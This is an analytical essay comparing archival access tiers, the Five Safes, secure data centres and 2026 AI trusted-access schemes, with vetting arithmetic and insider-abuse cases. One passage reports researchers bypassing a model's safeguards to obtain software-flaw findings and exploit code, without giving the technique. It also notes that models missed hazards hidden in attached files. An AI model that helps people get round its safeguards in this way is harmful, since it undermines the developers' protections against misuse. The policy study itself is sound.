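| Open | No ground for restriction | Ask for it in the library, or view a digital copy without registering |
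| Open with advisory | Could cause offence or distress | Click through a warning online; copying may be limited |
| By appointment | Fragile, hazardous, very large, off site or uncatalogued | Register and book; staff review the item before allowing copies |
| Restricted | Protected by law, medical confidentiality or legal privilege | Register, apply, sign a form, make no copies and leave names out of notes |
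| Safeguarded | Access must be essential to the reader's research | Apply to a review panel, read on site, make no copies and identify nobody in the results |
| Closed | Access must be in the public interest and infringe nobody's rights, or be for medical research under a special legal power | Show that an exception applies |

Staff decide who can see restricted material mainly by what is in the file, but for safeguarded material, a stricter tier, they also consider whether the particular reader needs it. Wellcome Collection's *Safeguarded access* gives images of child sexual abuse as an example of safeguarded material. The reader explains the request on a short form, and a panel weighs the legal and ethical risks and replies within a month. Readers with permission can't bring in a phone with a camera.

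Another category, "temporarily unavailable", covers items that are away on loan, under repair or waiting for a sensitivity review. AI developers could use a similar label while they decide whether a new capability is dangerous, so that users learn the matter is under review instead of getting a refusal that looks permanent.

Some people fall outside the tiers. Depositors get greater access to the papers they deposited than other readers do. According to Wellcome Collection's *Access Exceptions*, staff who catalogue or repair closed material can handle it and are "trusted not to look at material unnecessarily". But if the same staff want to use the collections for research, they have to order items and read them in the reading room. AI developers could apply the same rule to employees who can use their models without safeguards. Engineers who test the biology classifiers need to see dangerous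 answers, but they should apply like anyone else if they want such access for their own biology projects.

### What a reading room controls

The US National Archives' *Research Room Rules* require readers to show photo identification in person and get a card, which lasts a year. Readers leave coats, pens and notebooks outside, and the archive supplies pencils and marked paper. The only bag they can bring in is a clear plastic one, at most ten inches square, for electronics and medicine. They may use one box, one folder and one file at a time, and may not pass documents to another reader. Staff may be present whenever anyone is using records, and may inspect a desk without notice. Readers need approval before photographing anything, partly so that staff can check whether the copy must carry a declassification tag. Everything readers take out is inspected, and in some buildings staff lock their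 copies in a bag that only security can open.

Most of these rules protect the physical documents. The archive limits readers to one file at a time so that they don't put pages back in the wrong box. The underlying regulation, eCFR's *Using Records and Donated Historical Materials* (2004), treats the exit inspection as a way to stop people removing documents. In Britain, the National Archives' *Researching in our reading rooms* describes similar precautions, with a bag check, security barriers and a limit of one boxed item at the desk. But readers there may photograph documents with a phone if they turn off the flash, so they can take home the contents of a whole file.

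Wellcome Collection uses a reading room to protect the information too, by banning copies and making readers anonymise their notes. These rules work well for a long file, which nobody can memorise, but do little to protect a single name or the one missing step in a laboratory method, which a reader can easily remember.

The limit of one box at a time has the useful side effect of slowing down anyone trying to go through an entire collection. The American regulation also lets staff ask why someone wants a large quantity of documents. A developer could similarly cap the number of detailed answers a user gets on a sensitive subject in a day, and ask for an explanation when someone reaches the cap. That would help against a person assembling a plan from many harmless-looking pieces, though it would not stop someone who needs only one answer.

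### The Five Safes

Statistical offices have a harder problem than most archives. Economists and doctors want to study individual tax and health records that nobody could lawfully publish. In early 2003 the board of Britain's Office for National Statistics considered a plan to let academics analyse such records under controlled conditions. The plan came with a framework of four parts, and by 2008 the office had added a fifth. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace how it spread to statistical agencies from Mexico to New Zealand. *The Five Safes* puts the parts as questions, which in slightly shortened form are:

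- Safe projects: is this use of the data lawful, ethical and sensible?
- Safe people: can the users be trusted to use it properly?
- Safe settings: does the place where they work limit misuse and mistakes?
- Safe data: could the data themselves reveal someone's identity?
- Safe outputs: could the published results do so?

Green and Ritchie describe the Five Safes as "scales, not targets", which an organisation adjusts together, although the name misleads people into thinking that a scheme must be completely safe on all five counts. An organisation that publishes a dataset openly online has no control over people, projects, settings or outputs, so it must anonymise the data fully. If researchers can use the data only inside a secure facility, the organisation may need to remove little more than names, because the other four controls are strong. A file that researchers download under licence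 falls between the two.

The framework sets no standard for how much control is enough. Green and Ritchie mention a British government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless. They leave AI modelling out of their discussion because it raises different problems. The framework is still useful for AI access schemes because it makes a missing control easy to see.

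### One request through a secure data centre

Suppose a researcher in Northern Ireland wants to know whether people in poor areas wait longer for operations. She first takes a course on data security, the penalties for breaches and how to produce statistics that don't identify anyone. The UK Data Service requires this training for every member of a team that wants to use its own secure facility (*Apply to access non-ONS controlled data*). She then applies to the Office for National Statistics for accreditation, which takes three to five weeks and puts her details on a public register (*Researcher approvals and training*).

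Her project needs separate approval. ADR UK's *Data access* explains that reviewers consider the project's ethics and check that the data she requested match her research question. If she is studying waiting times, she has no obvious need for psychiatric notes, however trustworthy she is.

She does the analysis inside a secure computer system, on records without names. She can look at individual patients' rows there, but she can't take out even a summary table until someone has checked it. Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service (HBS) supplies health data for research in this way. HBS (2026) asks researchers to list on a request form the files they want released. They must supply the counts behind each graph for checking. They must also save the graph as a flat image, because a chart copied from a spreadsheet can carry the original data inside it. Clearing final results can take up to 20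 working days.

Ritchie and Springbett's *Checking research outputs for confidentiality risks* explains why such checks are needed with a table of earnings in a small village, which could reveal what the best-paid resident earns. Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal one person's pay when combined. Suppose one table gives the average pay of a village's ten workers as £30,000, and another gives the average without the doctor as £25,000. The ten earn £300,000 in total and the other nine earn £225,000, so the doctor earns £75,000. A checker who saw only one table would find nothing wrong.

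Once the checker clears a table, the centre mostly loses control over it. At the Office for National Statistics, researchers can keep cleared results indefinitely and share them within the terms of the project, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*.

The check works because the useful result differs from the sensitive material. A researcher can take an average out of the centre without taking the individual records that the centre protects. But in the most dangerous parts of biology, the useful result is often the dangerous one. If a summary of a method for making a virus more contagious is detailed enough for a colleague to repeat the work, an attacker can learn from it too.

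Computer security is somewhat easier. A company that finds a flaw in its software can release a fix and keep the attack method to itself, although a skilled attacker can sometimes work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

### What developers offered in 2026

Most people used public models, which treated all users alike and relied on training and classifiers to block dangerous answers. Above these, OpenAI ran two schemes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models for the research described in their applications, such as vaccine development or supervised teaching. Each organisation must appoint someone to oversee access and must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary.

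The second scheme provides GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences. It began as a preview for approved American companies such as Amgen and Moderna, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* reported. By November 2026 it had two tiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes a newer model based on GPT-6. Organisations with Discovery access must pass another review to get Research access.

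Discovery users get an older model and stricter monitoring than Research users. This follows the logic of the Five Safes, because Research customers have been through a further review. Even within an approved organisation, administrators have to give individual users permission, and the organisation can't build the model into a product for outsiders. In *Request access*, the form for the original preview, OpenAI expects customers to admit only people with "a defined, approved need".

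Anthropic restricted its Mythos models, which are very good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations for use in cyber defence. The purpose of a request is hard to judge in this field because defenders and attackers both start by looking for flaws. Ownership is a better guide, since a bank that wants to test its own payment system can prove that it runs the system and a stranger usually can't.

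### Download or remote access

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed tiers for specialised biological AI tools, such as programs that design proteins. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four risk levels. A model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules is at level 1. A model that designs variants of a common gene therapy virus to evade existing immunity is at level 3. Level 4 includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data on how variants behave.

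The conditions also depend on whether users download the whole model or send requests to a copy on the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API).

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Those users, if they have a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
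| 4, high | Those users, if they have a specific project that needs it | Those users, if they have a reason |

From level 2 upwards, if the model stays on the developer's computers, users only have to meet the conditions for the level below. The developer can ask less of each person because it can watch for unusual patterns of requests and keep its safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting the model this way can also widen access, because many scientists lack the computers or skills to run a downloaded model. They accept that it has a drawback for science, since other researchers may need the code and weights to check a result, and many journals require authors to release them.

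Some of the lower-risk tiers in Carter and Butchello's scheme depend on oversight that barely exists yet. They say that many monitoring methods need further development, and that small academic groups may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system when staff leave. They also rate each tool as a whole, which works for a program that does one job. But a frontier model can both explain photosynthesis and help design a virus, so its developer has to assign tiers to kinds of question as well as to models.

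### Which of the five is missing

Applying the Five Safes to AI requires defining "data" as the model's knowledge and capabilities, and "outputs" as its answers and the work people produce with them.

| Scheme | People | Projects | Settings | Data | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model with classifiers | Almost anyone | No control | Developer's servers | Some developers filter training text | Automatic check on answers |
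| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Approved uses | OpenAI's servers and the customer's own controls | Mainline models | No clearance before results leave |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved organisations and users | Internal research | Approved workspaces | Model depends on tier | Safeguards depend on tier; no clearance before results leave |
| Mythos | Selected organisations | Cyber defence | Hosted by or for Anthropic | Advanced cyber capability | Largely up to the user |
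| Carter and Butchello's framework | Stricter as risk rises | Reason or project needed at higher levels | Download or API | Tools rated by risk | Screening possible through an API |

Public models have no real checks on users or their projects, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the classifier, which is a weak safeguard in biology. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that filters suit the subject badly because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. They would rely more on checking customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The tests in which models missed hazards hidden in attached files support their criticism of filters. But this isn't a reason to drop filters, since developers can't vet the millions of people who use a public model, and some dangerous requests are easy to recognise.

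The trusted-access schemes for AI models lack a check on what users take away. A secure data centre lets a researcher see sensitive records but controls what she takes out. An approved user of an AI model can copy a sensitive answer straight into an email. The developer may have screened the answer before the user saw it, but OpenAI's published terms include no later stage at which someone clears the finished work.

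Requiring an output check everywhere would be a mistake. Waiting 20 working days for each result would make the models useless for most research, and few reviewers have the expertise to check the results. Data centres use the check mainly to catch honest mistakes by people they have trained, and it would be much less effective against a malicious insider, who could photograph the screen. But for the few projects that involve the most dangerous methods, a developer could require users to work in an isolated system and have a second specialist review anything they want to export.

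Access to training data needs more attention too. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) discusses the Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal alongside another, published in *Science*, on governing the biological data that developers use to train models. The two proposals depend on each other because, if a tool's code and training data are both public, a competent team with enough computing power can rebuild the tool, whatever conditions its developer puts on the finished model. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans to use managed access as a foundation and add both data safeguards and an AI agent that monitors for misuse.

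### Friction without prohibition

A scheme can also discourage people without refusing them, by adding friction. This ranges from Wellcome Collection's click-through warning, which takes a second, to accreditation for secure data, which takes weeks.

In 1989, the US Supreme Court treated friction as legally significant in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with a corrupt congressman's help. Much of the information in such summaries was already public in courthouses or local police stations. The court still let the FBI withhold the summary. It saw a vast difference between a computerised summary in one place and the "practical obscurity" of records that someone might find by searching the whole country.

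This is a good description of what a capable AI model can remove. The Geological Survey's spokesman had a similar worry about the water-supply disc. But obscurity stops some people more than others. It usually kept a curious neighbour from assembling a person's record, but it never stopped a company that could pay an investigator to visit courthouses. The ruling also concerned one man's privacy, and a court might weigh scientific knowledge differently.

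*Censored* (2018), by the political scientist Margaret Roberts, provides evidence on a much larger scale, from China. Roberts argues that the Chinese government controls what most people read through friction more than fear. Officials block or slow some websites and rank others low in search results, so reaching them takes more time and effort. People with strong political interests or good technical skills use software to get round the blocks, while most people read something else and may never notice what they missed.

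In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang report following about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months. To test the effect of removing friction, they gave some of the students free software for reaching the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang then used quizzes with rewards to encourage some students to visit those sites for a few months. Many kept reading after the rewards stopped, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially.

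So cost was only part of what had kept the students away. They also knew little about what they were missing, and valued it once they found out. This fits Bostrom's warning about attention hazards. The experiment was about news, though, and students who ignore a foreign newspaper may have little in common with people who want to build a weapon.

Friction can also backfire. In 2014, the Chinese authorities suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that the block led many users to get software that evaded it, which gave them access to other blocked sites too (*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, 2018). An AI developer that suddenly makes a popular use harder could similarly send people to a model with no safeguards, and they might keep using it for other questions.

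### Whom friction stops

Friction mostly stops people who don't much want the answer. It is a sensible way to keep a distressing photograph from someone who comes across it by accident, but it is unlikely to stop an attacker, who may have spent months on a plan and will put up with a form and a day's delay.

In one version of the earlier invented example, with five would-be attackers and 100,000 legitimate users, only one model could help. Refusing everyone prevented £5 million of expected harm and cost legitimate users £2 million, a net gain of £3 million if nobody bypassed the refusal.

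Now suppose the developer answers, but only after a form and a day's wait that cost each user £10 in trouble. The 30,000 legitimate users who care least give up, losing only £5 each, or £150,000 in total. The other 70,000 wait and lose £10 each, or £700,000. The total cost is £850,000, less than half the cost of refusal. But to do better than refusal, the wait would have to prevent more than £3.85 million of harm, which means stopping four of the five attackers. The Chinese evidence suggests that people with a strong motive are the last to give up.

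In the example, the total expected harm where similar help was available elsewhere was £50,000, or 50p per legitimate question. Even if friction stopped every attacker, it would be worthwhile only if it cost legitimate users less than 50p per question on average.

Friction that makes users identify themselves is more likely to deter an attacker than friction that only delays them, because someone who would happily wait a day may not want to give a real name. But it also frightens off people with good reasons for privacy. One of the people Carter and Butchello consulted said that some scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. A developer should ask for a name only where it would otherwise have to refuse the request, and leave ordinary science free of both kinds of friction.

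### Assigning three biology questions

Suppose a developer runs a frontier model on its own servers and has to assign three questions to access tiers. A student asks how a vaccine made from a weakened virus protects people. A laboratory technician asks why a standard procedure keeps failing to grow a virus that causes serious disease. A third person asks which changes would make a pathogen spread more easily between people.

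The first question belongs in the public tier because the answer is in any textbook and an attacker would gain almost nothing from it. The model should answer fully, with no form, delay or warning, even though the question contains the word "virus".

The second is a good candidate for trusted access. Troubleshooting help is hard to get from a book, and many hospitals and vaccine laboratories need it. An ordinary user would get a general explanation, marked as incomplete, and a note that approved laboratories can apply for the practical details. The technician would get those details if her employer had approval, her project involved that virus and she was working in its approved workspace. If she asked about an unrelated pathogen, she would get the public answer.

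The model should refuse the third in both of those tiers. A technician with permission to grow one virus has no special claim to this information, just as Discovery customers have no automatic right to the Research models. If a government laboratory had a strong case for such work, the developer would need strict controls on all five Safes: named users, one approved project, an isolated system, a model that helps only with that project, and a specialist who checks everything before it leaves. If the developer can't provide all five, it should keep the third tier closed to everyone.

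The developer would then need to test the rules on real questions. If half of an undergraduate microbiology course ended up in the second tier, the rule for that tier would be too broad. If approved laboratories kept asking for help that only the third tier allowed, the developer would need to find out whether it had misjudged their work or their work had changed.

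## Deciding who gets in: vetting readers and users

The laboratory technician who wants help growing a virus can get it only if her employer has approval, so someone has to confirm that the employer is a real laboratory, that she works there and that the project is what she says it is. Vetting means checking a person's identity, affiliation or purpose in this way before granting access. Archivists vet every reader lightly and a few of them more closely. They have good rules for treating applicants fairly, but much less experience of identifying someone who wants to kill people.

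### Equal terms and written exceptions

The International Council on Archives expects every reader to show identification and give a name, address and contact details. Archivists must not discriminate by race, gender, religion, belief or social status, and should help readers who are disabled or cannot read. The council also suggests that archives publicly correct common misunderstandings, such as the belief that only a university's students can use its archives.

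If a file is closed, the archivist checks whether the reader fits an exception in the archive's written access policy. The reader has to show only the credentials that prove the exception applies. Victims of serious crimes under international law may see closed files that contain evidence they need to assert their rights. Officials may see their own office's records if their duties require it. Some archives let medical researchers compile statistics from closed files if they promise in writing not to identify anyone. Anyone who wants classified security records must bring a statement from the agency that classified them.

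The archive writes these exceptions down before anyone applies, so readers can find out what they will have to prove, and staff have less room to favour people they like. The council discourages donors from asking to approve readers one by one, partly because access then depends on the donor answering letters.

The council also has a rule that if an archive reviews a closed item and shows it to one member of the general public, everyone else may see it under the same conditions. The rule doesn't apply to people admitted under an exception, so a patient can read her own medical file without giving others access to it. But an archivist who wants to open a file for a charming, well-known historian has to consider whether a stranger could see it too.

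AI developers can adopt both rules. If a model will give an answer to one unvetted user, the developer should assume that all of them can get it, and shouldn't let the answer depend on persistence or flattery. Every vetted user who meets the published conditions for a tier should get access to it. A sales team will be tempted to waive a condition for a large customer or keep a small one waiting, and a written rule makes both harder.

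### Why archivists distrust confidentiality agreements

Some archives let readers see restricted papers if they sign a non-disclosure agreement or submit their manuscript for approval before publication. The International Council on Archives advises against this because it makes unauthorised disclosure much more likely, especially if readers can keep copies.

A signed agreement doesn't stop a reader from repeating what they have seen. It only gives the archive grounds for complaint afterwards. Approving manuscripts also puts archivists in charge of what historians may write. The council prefers redaction, which leaves readers free to use the rest of the material.

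The council still accepts a written promise from medical researchers, but like users of a secure data centre, they can publish averages without exposing anyone. Someone who needs the secret itself has a much stronger reason to break a promise.

The same reasoning limits what a developer can expect from its terms of use. A contract may stop a drug company from carelessly passing on a sensitive answer, because the company has money and a reputation to lose, but someone planning a mass killing won't worry about being sued.

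### Special permission in Europe

Archives with written exceptions can still apply them unevenly. *Access to Archives in the Digital Age* (Friedewald, Székely and Karaboga, 2024) reports an October 2022 survey of national archives and their users in the Council of Europe's member states. In 27 countries, or 84% of those whose archives answered, readers could apply for special permission to see restricted documents. Twenty-six of these countries accepted applications for scientific research, 24 for private legal reasons and 18 for journalism.

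While 70% of academic users said that archives usually granted such requests, 78% of civil-society organisations said that archives usually rejected theirs. The two groups may have asked for different files, so the figures don't prove that archives favoured academics. But a gap this large should worry anyone who relies on affiliation to vet applicants.

Some archives had also turned readers away because they weren't qualified enough or because the documents seemed unnecessary for their topic. Friedewald and colleagues say both reasons violate the Council of Europe's 2000 recommendation on access. They think an archive may ask about a reader's topic only to compile statistics or plan its own work, and they regard any other use of the question as left over from when archivists acted as censors.

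That objection is too strict for dangerous methods, because a developer can't decide how much detail a vaccine laboratory needs without knowing what the laboratory is doing. The objection is sound for everything else, though, so a developer shouldn't ask ordinary users to justify an interest in virology.

Both groups of users wanted archives to open files to everyone instead of granting permission person by person. In most of the countries, a successful application gave access only to the applicant, so the next reader had to apply too.

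### Physicians and banned books

The Catholic Church ran one of the longest-lasting permit systems. From 1559, its Roman Index banned the complete works of many Protestant authors, whatever the subject, so Italian physicians lost medical textbooks. One banned author was Leonhart Fuchs, a Lutheran who wrote a famous book on medicinal plants.

The historian Hannah Marcus describes in *Forbidden Knowledge* (2020) how physicians regained access to books the Church had banned. They could ask the Church for a licence to read them, and would typically argue that the books were necessary for medicine. The Church wanted readers who were learned and sound in their faith. A licence covered only its holder, usually ran for a limited time, and could require him to cross out offending passages or even the author's name.

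The licences kept useful medical knowledge in circulation. Marcus argues that the physicians' petitions also helped make usefulness an accepted reason for tolerating controversial knowledge. But the ban itself was far too broad, since a Lutheran's account of a herb posed no religious danger. The Church had planned to correct many of the books so that Catholics could read them without special permission, and it relied on physicians to help find what needed cutting. The work went so slowly that Rome published only one volume of official corrections, in 1607. Physicians had to keep applying for licences, and people without a profession or good contacts were less likely to get one.

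### The Soviet closed stacks

From the 1920s until the late 1980s, Soviet libraries kept politically unwelcome works in closed stacks known as the *spetskhran*, short for "special storage". These works included books by émigrés and purged politicians, and much of the foreign press. By the 1980s, the Lenin Library in Moscow had hundreds of thousands of items in its closed stacks.

A reader normally needed a letter from an employer or research institute stating the topic of the work, and staff could refuse books that did not seem to fit that topic. The public catalogue did not list the closed books, so readers had trouble knowing what to ask for.

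The letter showed that an institution would vouch for the reader. The state controlled nearly every institution, so people who had fallen out with the authorities lost access to the evidence against those authorities. Applicants also had to reveal what they wanted to read. The system allowed some serious research by readers whom officials already trusted, but it shut out many of the people with the most reason to look. Librarians moved most of the books to the general collections when Mikhail Gorbachev's government relaxed censorship.

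### New Zealand's exemptions

New Zealand's permits are closer to the problem AI developers face, because they concern a document that might inspire murder. On 15 March 2019 a gunman circulated a manifesto just before killing 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Eight days later David Shanks, the country's Chief Censor, classified the manifesto as objectionable. This made it a crime to possess or distribute it, with a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison for possession and 14 for distribution.

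Journalists, academics and other researchers with a legitimate reason to study the manifesto could apply for an exemption. Shanks distinguished the manifesto from hateful but legal opinions because he judged that its author had designed it to encourage further killings.

This restriction was far narrower than the Church's or the Soviet one. It covered a single text, officials explained it publicly, and people with a professional need had a lawful way to read it. Critics, including the Free Speech Coalition, objected that ordinary citizens also needed to understand what had motivated the killer.

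The greater weakness was that the manifesto had already spread around the world. New Zealand could punish its own residents for keeping a copy but couldn't remove the document from foreign websites. In May 2022 a gunman who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, named the Christchurch killer as an inspiration. The ban may still have helped within New Zealand by keeping the text from some people who would never have searched hard for it. But careful researchers applied for permission while anyone determined to break the law could read the same pages without it. Requiring a permit for an AI model's answer has the same weakness if another model with no safeguards will give that answer to anyone.

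### OpenAI's application for biologists

OpenAI asks more of applicants to its biology scheme than any archive asks of an ordinary reader. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, belong to the organisation they represent and have authority to apply on its behalf. Their research must also fit the organisation's mission. A vaccine institute that wants to study influenza would easily meet that last requirement, but an advertising agency would have to justify the same request.

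The organisation also needs channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insiders who abuse their position. OpenAI's examples of these controls include regular reviews of who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate.

Comparing a project with the organisation's mission is a good idea because a reviewer can check the mission against published papers, company records and years of previous work. The reviewer has no similar way to check a stranger's stated purpose. To pass the test, an attacker would also have to infiltrate a real institution or build a convincing false one.

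The insider controls are harder to verify. The organisation declares on the form that it has them, and OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time but doesn't promise to inspect anything. Giving false information is a serious breach of contract, and a customer that breaks the terms may have to pay OpenAI's costs if a third party sues. A front company set up for one attack wouldn't care about these penalties, though a hospital would.

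OpenAI publishes its requirements, as archivists would want, but does not promise to admit everyone who meets them. It can change its terms by posting a new version, and the form describes no appeal. A rejected laboratory could therefore have trouble finding out whether it lacked a document or OpenAI didn't want it as a customer. OpenAI could fix much of this by stating which requirements are essential and telling rejected applicants which one they failed.

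### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use the newest models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States.

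According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. As with the bird flu papers in 2011, officials had announced a restriction before anyone could put it into practice.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. This suggests the restriction denied attackers very little help, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody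 in the cybersecurity industry thought the government's action had a factual basis.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 unnamed customers approved by the administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, more than 100 of them according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

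| Model | Who could use it during the restrictions | How the restrictions ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Nobody from 12 June | Government lifted the controls on 30 June; public access returned on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Nobody from 12 June, then selected US organisations from 26 June | Government lifted the controls on 30 June; Anthropic still offered the model only to selected partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 20 approved customers from 26 June | OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July after a government review |

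To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the change and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

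The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed GPT-5.6. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington and made "many changes" during the talks. According to Quartz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that the company did not consider a government-curated list of users sustainable.

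Government vetting continued after these limits ended. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partners who would get their most capable cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary. In August it completed a framework for testing new models and giving "trusted partners" early access, but showed the details only to participating companies. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing for a status without knowing its rules.

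Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, had complained in June that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." This is the main difference from archival practice, in which an archivist who admits someone to a closed file can point to an exception that existed before the person applied. A hospital left off the government's list had no published test to meet. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy also favours large companies, because they took part in the discussions while the government largely left out open-source developers.

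Officials have a reason to keep part of the framework secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, notes that a classified threshold determines which models the government reviews first. Publishing that threshold could show an adversary which abilities worry the government most. The conditions that a bank or a hospital must meet to become a trusted partner would not reveal this, so the government could publish them and keep the technical threshold secret.

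### How accurate vetting has to be

Published rules would make vetting fairer but no better at finding attackers, who are hard to find because they are so rare. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and ten are malicious. A check that is right 99% of the time for both honest and malicious applicants will wrongly reject about 1,000 honest people. It will catch 9.9 of the ten attackers on average, with roughly a 90% chance of catching all ten.

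Only about one in 100 of the people the vetting process rejects is an attacker. Anyone who treated a rejection as evidence of bad intent and reported the person to an employer or the police would be wrong nearly every time.

The figures change quickly with accuracy. The table assumes that each attacker applies once and that the check judges each one independently.

| Attackers caught | Honest applicants accepted | Honest people rejected | Attackers admitted, on average | Chance that at least one gets in |
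|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 99% | 99% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 10,000 | 1 | 65% |
| 50% | 99% | 1,000 | 5 | Over 99% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. A check can accept nearly all honest applicants because most of them have genuine documents, but a well-prepared attacker will have convincing documents too. An attacker can also apply again under another name. Even if a check catches 99% of false applications, someone who submits ten has about a 10% chance of getting in.

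A crude rule can do much worse than any of these checks. If half of the 100,000 applicants and eight of the ten attackers were foreign nationals, barring all foreign nationals would reject 49,992 honest people and still admit two attackers.

A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. Suppose a reviewer rechecks everyone the 99% check rejected, and is also right 99% of the time. The number of honest people turned away falls from 1,000 to about ten, while the average number of attackers admitted rises from 0.1 to 0.2. That is an excellent trade for most kinds of sensitive help, though perhaps not for the few methods that could cause mass death. If the reviewer rereads the same form, the two checks will tend to make the same mistakes, removing much of the benefit.

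In practice a developer won't know which row of the table applies to it. It can estimate how many honest people it rejects by thoroughly investigating a sample of rejected applicants. But if only ten of 100,000 people are attackers, it can't learn much from them about how well it stops attackers. It could hire testers to apply with false identities and invented companies, and count how many get through. This would be similar to Hauptman's test of reference desks. Real attackers might be better or worse at getting through than the testers, but testing would still be better than assuming a 99% success rate.

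Vetting may also stop some attackers without anyone having to recognise them, because having to give a real name can deter them from applying. Honest people who are put off for the same reason won't appear in any count of rejections.

### Approved readers who abused trust

Some people pass every check and later misuse their access. Sandy Berger had been President Clinton's national security adviser and had a high security clearance. In 2002 and 2003 he visited the US National Archives to review classified papers that investigators of the September 2001 attacks wanted. He took several documents out of the building and later cut some of them up. He pleaded guilty in 2005, and a judge fined him $50,000.

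Hardly anyone had better credentials than Berger, so stricter vetting would not have kept him out. The archive's mistake was to relax its rules because of who he was. Staff let him read in a senior official's office instead of a secure reading room, and sometimes left him alone. When they became suspicious, they numbered the documents before his last visit, which allowed them to discover that some were missing. They had no such record for his earlier visits, so nobody can be sure that he took nothing else.

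Barry Landau, a collector of presidential memorabilia, got similar results with less impressive credentials. He and an assistant stole thousands of documents from archives, where he brought cupcakes for the staff. In 2012 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

In biology, the best-known suspect also had permission to work with dangerous material. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and the National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a verified identity, a respected employer and a legitimate reason to work with the organism, and could probably have met the published requirements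 for OpenAI's scheme.

Checking affiliation therefore helps keep out strangers but is weak evidence that an insider can be trusted. A developer should approve a named person for a particular project and a limited time, and withdraw that approval when the person changes jobs. Nobody should get easier conditions for being eminent or friendly. The controls described in the previous section, such as an isolated system and a second specialist for the most dangerous work, are meant for insiders, including eminent and friendly ones.

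### Applicants without an institution

Rules based on affiliation shut out some people with good reasons to apply, including retired scientists, founders of very small companies, members of community laboratories and independent researchers who look for software flaws. Scientists in poorer countries may work for institutions that a reviewer in California has never heard of.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for dealing only with organisations in biology. An organisation can supervise its staff, investigate a complaint and cut off someone who leaves, none of which an individual can do alone. But the European survey suggests that when affiliation becomes the main test, honest people without an institution are turned away, and a good overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose that 5,000 of the honest applicants in the earlier example have no institution. If the check turned away 750 of them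 and only 250 of everyone else, it would still be 99% accurate on honest people overall, despite rejecting 15% of the independent applicants and about 0.3% of the others. Developers should publish the two rates separately.

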